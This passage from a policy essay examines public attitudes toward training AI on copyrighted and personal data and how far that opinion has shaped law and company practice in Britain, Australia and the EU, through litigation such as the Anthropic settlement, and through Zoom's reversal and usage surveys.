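| Party, in YouGov's US survey | Training on copyrighted data | 43% of Democrats opposed, 48% of Republicans |
| Age, in the German study | GM crops | Opponents averaged 45.0 years, supporters 39.8 |
| Gender, in the German study | GM crops | 55.4% of opponents were women, 39.5% of supporters |

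The sizes aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers asked different questions in different ways. Still, whether people use AI seems to matter much more than which party they support. As with CCIA's poll, it's unclear whether use leads to acceptance or the other way round. But Eriksson and colleagues also found a typical correlation of 0.21 between experience and acceptance for organisations' uses of AI, which people often had no choice about encountering. This is some evidence that experience itself makes a difference.

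Politics may matter more for other questions about AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which beliefs about AI's effects on the economy followed existing political divides in North America. Politicians have long argued about jobs, but few have tried to shape their voters' views on training data. The small gap between the parties on training could therefore grow if one of them takes up the issue.

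The age and gender gaps in the table are for GM crops and may not carry over to AI, although older people did show a larger penalty for AI art. The link with religion seems to differ between the two technologies. *God or the Machine* (2026) found that more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI, in representative samples of 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans. In the German study, opponents of GM crops said religion was slightly less important to them than supporters did. The link with knowledge may differ too. People who know less about AI tend to be more open to it, while Jauernig and colleagues cite research in which the most extreme opponents of GM food knew less about genetics than other people but thought they knew more.

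Doing creative work is the hardest predictor to assess, because researchers have mostly surveyed creators and the public separately, with different questions. Creators have more to lose from AI, which could make them more opposed to it, but many also use it, which could make them less so. Many of the writers and artists in those surveys would allow AI to be trained on their work on terms they considered fair, so an artist who strongly objects today may be easier to win over than a member of the public who objects for reasons no contract could address.

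## How far public judgment has changed law and company practice

An objection to AI training affects a developer only when someone acts on it. Voters can press for a law, creators can sue or stop sharing their work, and customers can leave. A company with a bad reputation may also struggle to get what it needs, such as a site for a data centre. People have tried most of these approaches, with mixed results. Industry bodies, campaign groups or lawyers usually led these efforts, so it is often hard to tell how much wider public opinion mattered.

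### Britain drops its opt-out plan

In December 2024 the British government asked for views on four options for copyright and AI training: leave the law alone, require a licence for all training, let developers train on protected works, or let them do so unless the owner opted out. The government preferred the opt-out but gave up that preference in March 2026. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that most respondents had rejected the opt-out.

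Well-known figures in the creative industries campaigned against any change that would allow AI training without explicit consent, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *UK Government Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The dispute spread to a data bill, which the two Houses of Parliament sent back and forth. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) explains that the government ended the standoff by promising a report on copyright and AI by 18 March 2026. In that report, the government dropped the opt-out.

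The wider public's influence is harder to trace. In YouGov's surveys, British opinion on scraping hardly moved between 2024 and March 2026, while the government changed its mind. Steady opinion can't explain that change by itself, although public sympathy may have made the musicians' campaign harder to ignore. The consultation provides little evidence of the wider public's influence, because most responses, including the many template letters, reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries.

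The opt-out also had little support among AI companies and researchers, some of whom complained that it would be stricter than the rules abroad and so wouldn't attract developers to Britain. The government's reasons for dropping it included gaps in the evidence, fast changes in the technology and in other countries' laws, and the strong views in the consultation.

Creators stopped a change they feared but didn't get the changes they wanted. The UK government said it wouldn't reform copyright until it was confident that the reforms would work, and it decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now. It offered to develop "best practice" for disclosing training data. *Protect creators' rights* (Phelan, 2026), a petition to Parliament, asked for a legal duty to disclose it instead. The petition collected at least 10,463 signatures, about a tenth of the number at which Parliament considers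 a debate, and the government replied by pointing to its review of best practice.

By October, it was unclear which minister was responsible for AI and copyright policy. In a published letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), the culture committee's chair, Caroline Dinenage, asked who it was and noted that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take.

### Australia's training exception

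The Australian government has changed course more often. Australian copyright law has no general exception for AI training, so developers who train there need permission. Simpsons' *Australian Government rules out text and data mining exception for AI training* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, sought views on creating an exception. Limelight's *Australian Government rules out Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception* reports that the Tech Council of Australia, the Business Council and several global technology companies had pushed for looser rules.

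In October the government rejected a copyright exception for AI developers. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland objected in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges* that an exception would let developers use creators' work free and without permission. Her department began studying paid collective licences instead. In December the Commission agreed that nothing currently justified changing the law, according to the recording industry body ARIA (2025), which welcomed the finding. The government repeated its position in April 2026, as quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026).

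*Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that AI companies, including Anthropic, were offering to invest billions of dollars in data centres in return for a copyright exception, and that the governing Labor Party was split. Earlier that month, creators had published an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026).

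On 15 July the Australian Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, sided with the creators. In *AI in Australia's interests*, he said that no company should train on Australian work unless the artist has control, including over the price, and called anything less "theft".

Two months later, Senator David Pocock released confidential government proposals. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options. In one, companies that had made deals with enough rights holders could train on any Australian work that its owner hadn't digitally protected. In the other, organisations that collect royalties would sell access to a whole field, such as music, including the work of people who had never joined them. Both options would include the work of an artist who did nothing, which is hard to reconcile with what Albanese had said about control.

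OpenAI had also hardened its position. The same week, its vice-president of global policy reportedly said the company "isn't ready" to discuss training in Australia while the copyright barriers remained. Capital Brief's *Government backs creatives over AI with copyright law reform* reports that a year earlier, another OpenAI executive had promised to work on investment whether or not Australia relaxed its copyright law.

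In November both sides lobbied hard. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents rights holders, wrote to Albanese that the options the government was considering would give creators a tiny fraction of their work's value. One option was statutory licensing, in which the law grants permission to use a work. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) describes "Not theirs to take", a campaign by the songwriters' body APRA AMCOS that asked people to sign a petition and write to their local members of parliament.

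In ARIA's poll, published the same month, 52% said they would be more likely to support a party that kept the permission rule, and 14% said they would be less likely (Laguilles, 2026, *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training*).

Later that month a parliamentary committee backed a new way to pay artists, one of more than 40 recommendations on AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reports that both main political groups supported the idea and the music industry opposed it. But APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work, in *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026). Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators’ work*, thinks the hard question of who gets paid and who gets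 asked is still open. A large law firm is exploring a class action.

Politicians have kept the promise of payment for artists but wavered on requiring their permission. Public opinion didn't decide the matter, since the government considered letting companies train by default, but it may have helped add payment to the proposals, which the original exception didn't include. Voters may want artists to get something but not change their vote over who gives permission. People often overstate how much an issue affects their vote, and copyright ranked low among the worries in Talbot Mills' survey. But lobbying by the music industry could explain the same pattern, and nothing on record shows which explanation is right.

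A country's copyright law also has limited reach. The UK government notes that developers often train in countries with the most flexible rules. The Australian creators' open letter followed reports that companies had already used Australian songs for training. Anthropic plans to lease part of a data centre in Queensland, and Information Age expects it to run Claude there but not train it there unless the law changes. So a developer may still train on a country's songs even if a strict law rules out a convenient location.

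### Personal data in Europe

The European dispute is mainly about people's own posts, photos and recordings. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One clause would recognise developing and running AI as a "legitimate interest", a ground for using personal data without consent, so people would have to object afterwards. Palstra reports that the European Parliament was still negotiating the text in December 2026 and that a joint committee vote was due in 2027.

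Neither public opposition nor the 100 civil society organisations that call the clause a "data grab" have got it removed so far. If Parliament removes it, we may not be able to tell which of them was responsible. People vs Big Tech released its poll alongside a protest at an AI summit in Brussels, so the poll was a lobbying tool as well as evidence of public opinion. Public opinion would be a more likely cause if politicians changed sides most often in the countries with the strongest opposition. But opposition was strong in all six EU countries polled, so there is little variation to compare.

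In an earlier case, a regulator's request delayed Meta's plans to train AI on user data. In 2024 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would train AI on their public posts. The privacy group noyb, which now campaigns against the Omnibus, complained to regulators in 11 countries. Meta paused in June after the Irish regulator asked it to. It went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices and an easier form for objecting, and a German court refused to stop it. Meta relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis, so the Omnibus would give an existing practice firmer legal support.

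The complaints delayed Meta by about eleven months and led to a better form. Users' anger may have encouraged noyb, but Meta stopped when a regulator with the power to fine it intervened.

### The Bartz settlement

Litigation has cost developers more than any campaign has. Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but its pirated library was not. In July 2025 he let the three authors who had sued represent the owners of hundreds of thousands of the pirated books. In September Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion for about 500,000 books, roughly $3,000 a book before legal fees.

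The legal risk is enough to explain this. US law normally sets damages between $750 and $150,000 for each work, with the highest awards reserved for deliberate infringement. For 500,000 books, that gives a range from

500,000 × $750 = $375 million to 500,000 × $150,000 = $75 billion.

A company facing that range has good reason to settle even if it is popular. Public opinion could still have influenced the settlement, because a jury would have set the damages. In Avery and Schuster's experiments, people judged a picture more harshly if they thought an AI had made it, and Anthropic's lawyers presumably didn't want to risk jurors feeling the same way about books. But we can't tell from the size of the settlement how much this worried them.

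The settlement also restricted training less than its price suggests. It covers past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training, but under Alsup's ruling the company can still buy second-hand books, scan them and train on them. Anthropic paid for how it got the books, so if most people object to training without consent, as the polls suggest, the largest payment so far doesn't address their complaint.

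Creators have filed over 100 copyright cases against AI companies, according to *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026), and some fail. In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, but during the trial it dropped its claim about the model's training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. Getty lost the rest of its copyright case in the High Court and has taken it to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

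### Licensing deals

Developers have also started to pay for some material without a court order. According to Laguilles, ARIA listed 18 deals between AI companies and the music industry in its submission to the Australian committee and says nine more have followed. Yet APRA AMCOS says no major AI platform has asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. Both statements could be true, because some of the deals are global agreements with record labels that include Australian artists.

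These deals may have less to do with public disapproval than with legal pressure and the value of the data. Companies paying to please the public would have reason to start with illustrators and novelists, who get more sympathy than a large record label. But a label has a much stronger legal department, and it can deliver millions of clean, labelled recordings at once, which may be worth paying for even when the law doesn't require it. The UK government says some people who responded to its consultation wanted fairer outcomes for individuals and small firms.

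We can't say much about what the deals have achieved because companies publish few of their terms, which also limits the British report. ARIA's chief executive argues that the money reaches creators only if AI companies have to ask permission. That fits with legal risk being the main cause of the deals, though she also has an interest in keeping the permission rule.

### When customers complain about their own data

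Ordinary complaints had their clearest success with Zoom, a video-call company that wasn't mainly an AI developer. In March 2023 Zoom changed its terms of service to wording that seemed to let it train AI on customers' calls. Hardly anyone noticed until August, when people shared the wording online. Within days Zoom rewrote the terms, and it soon promised not to use customers' audio, video or chats to train AI.

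No regulator or judge had ordered Zoom to give up the data, and the timing makes it very likely that it did so because of the complaints. But Zoom's position was unusual because its customers could easily switch to another service, and many of them, such as hospitals and law firms, have a legal duty to keep their calls confidential. Giving up the data also did little harm to Zoom's business, which is selling video calls.

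Ruth doesn't have this kind of leverage. When a company trains on her novel, its customers lose nothing, so any who cancelled would have to do it for her sake.

There is little sign that many people refuse to use AI because of how companies train it. No developer seems to have reported losing a large share of its customers over training data. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that 51% of US adults in Pew's February 2026 survey didn't use chatbots, and that 60% of those non-users attributed this to a lack of interest. Some of them may dislike how companies train AI and have chosen the closest available answer, but a mass boycott would probably have produced different survey results.

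Creators and publishers who withhold their work have more direct leverage, and the evidence described earlier suggests that some use it. But withholding affects only new material, because developers keep the copies they already have. The UK government also says that the technical tools for controlling access don't yet meet every rights holder's needs and that there are problems with compliance. An illustrator who takes her portfolio offline immediately loses clients but deprives the developer of only a few hundred pictures out of billions.

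Data centres may give the public more influence over AI companies, because neighbours will notice one being built, whereas a company can train on a novel without its author's knowledge. Albanese similarly said that AI needs Australia's land and energy, so Australia can "determine AI's social licence", meaning the conditions on which the public will tolerate it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. The opposition has more to do with concerns such as electricity bills than with copyright, so a developer could lose a planning dispute to people who don't care how it trains its models.

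### Using AI while distrusting the companies

Surveys of use are the main evidence that disapproval doesn't limit developers much. In the Pew survey, 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. The Annenberg survey covered 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain in December 2025.

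| Survey | Use of AI | Hopes and fears | Trust, worry or regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, reported by The Next Web | 49% use chatbots | 40% expect AI to be worse for society | 59% have little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 67% used AI at least a few times in the past month | 17% expect a positive impact on the country, 42% a negative one | 65% say the government has done too little to regulate AI |
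| Rutgers University | 72% have used a major AI tool | 46% have confidence in AI to act in the public interest | 50% are worried, 30% are angry |
| Enock and Margetts | 93% have used a chatbot | 77% are enthusiastic about possible benefits | 70% are worried about potential risks |

The British figure for use is too high for the country as a whole. Enock and Margetts recruited people from an online panel, and 89% of them rated their digital skills as good or very good. They cite an Ipsos study for the BBC in which 58% had used a chatbot. British attitudes may also look more positive because of who was sampled, and because it is easy to agree with a statement about "possible benefits".

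These totals imply that some Americans use chatbots and also distrust the companies. If 49% use chatbots and 59% distrust the companies, at least 8% must do both (49 + 59 − 100). If use and trust were unrelated, about 29% would (0.49 × 0.59). In the British survey, at least 47% were both enthusiastic and worried.

In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults, so daily use seems to go with hardly any less worry. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI rose from 50% to 72%, and the share who said they were angry about it rose from 19% to 30%. Rutgers didn't report how many of the new users were angry.

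### Acceptance, dependence or lack of choice

People can use a product more while disapproving of it more, because quitting the product and supporting a law have different effects. Suppose a chatbot saves Tom two hours a week, and he thinks the company wronged Ruth by training on her novel. If he cancels, he loses the two hours, the company loses one of its hundreds of millions of users, and Ruth gains nothing. If a law makes every company pay her, he still has his chatbot. So Tom can reasonably keep using it and support the law.

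The Annenberg survey fits this explanation. Even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% said the government had done too little to regulate it. People also seem to separate the product from the company that makes it, so they can trust a chatbot's answers and still think its developer is greedy. Between 63% and 70% of the British participants trusted chatbots' answers at least somewhat on subjects such as health, elections and legal matters.

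Work is the most obvious case where people lack a choice about using AI. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work, up from 32%, and 31% said their job required it. If everyone in that 31% does use it, about 70% of the people who use AI at work have to. A developer can't take their use as a sign of approval, since they would have to use it even if they disliked it.

But employers requiring AI use can't account for most of the growth. In the same survey, 68% of adults used AI for personal purposes, up from 45%. Only 72% had used a major AI tool, so at most about 4% of adults could have used one only for work. Most users therefore chose to use AI in their own lives, at least in the sense that nobody made them.

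That choice is limited, however. Search engines and other products now have AI built in, and many people in Pew's survey used devices with AI features without thinking of them as AI. Switching chatbots doesn't help much either. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all faced copyright suits over training, so someone who objects to training on copyrighted work would have trouble finding a major developer that avoids it.

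Dependence is harder to measure. People depend on AI if they would like to stop using it but can't without losing something important, such as a skill they no longer practise or advice they can't afford elsewhere. In Enock and Margetts' survey, 31% of those who used chatbots at least weekly used them for personal and emotional support. Some of them might find it hard to stop, but people can like a chatbot's advice without depending on it, and none of these surveys asked what they would do without one.

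The figures suggest that a large part of the public tolerates AI rather than accepting it. In the Rutgers surveys, use grew by 22 points while confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46%. If use led to approval, confidence should have risen too. Over the same period, Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44%, and Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. Using chatbots is unlikely to have moved the two parties in opposite directions, so politics probably explains more of the change. Still, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.
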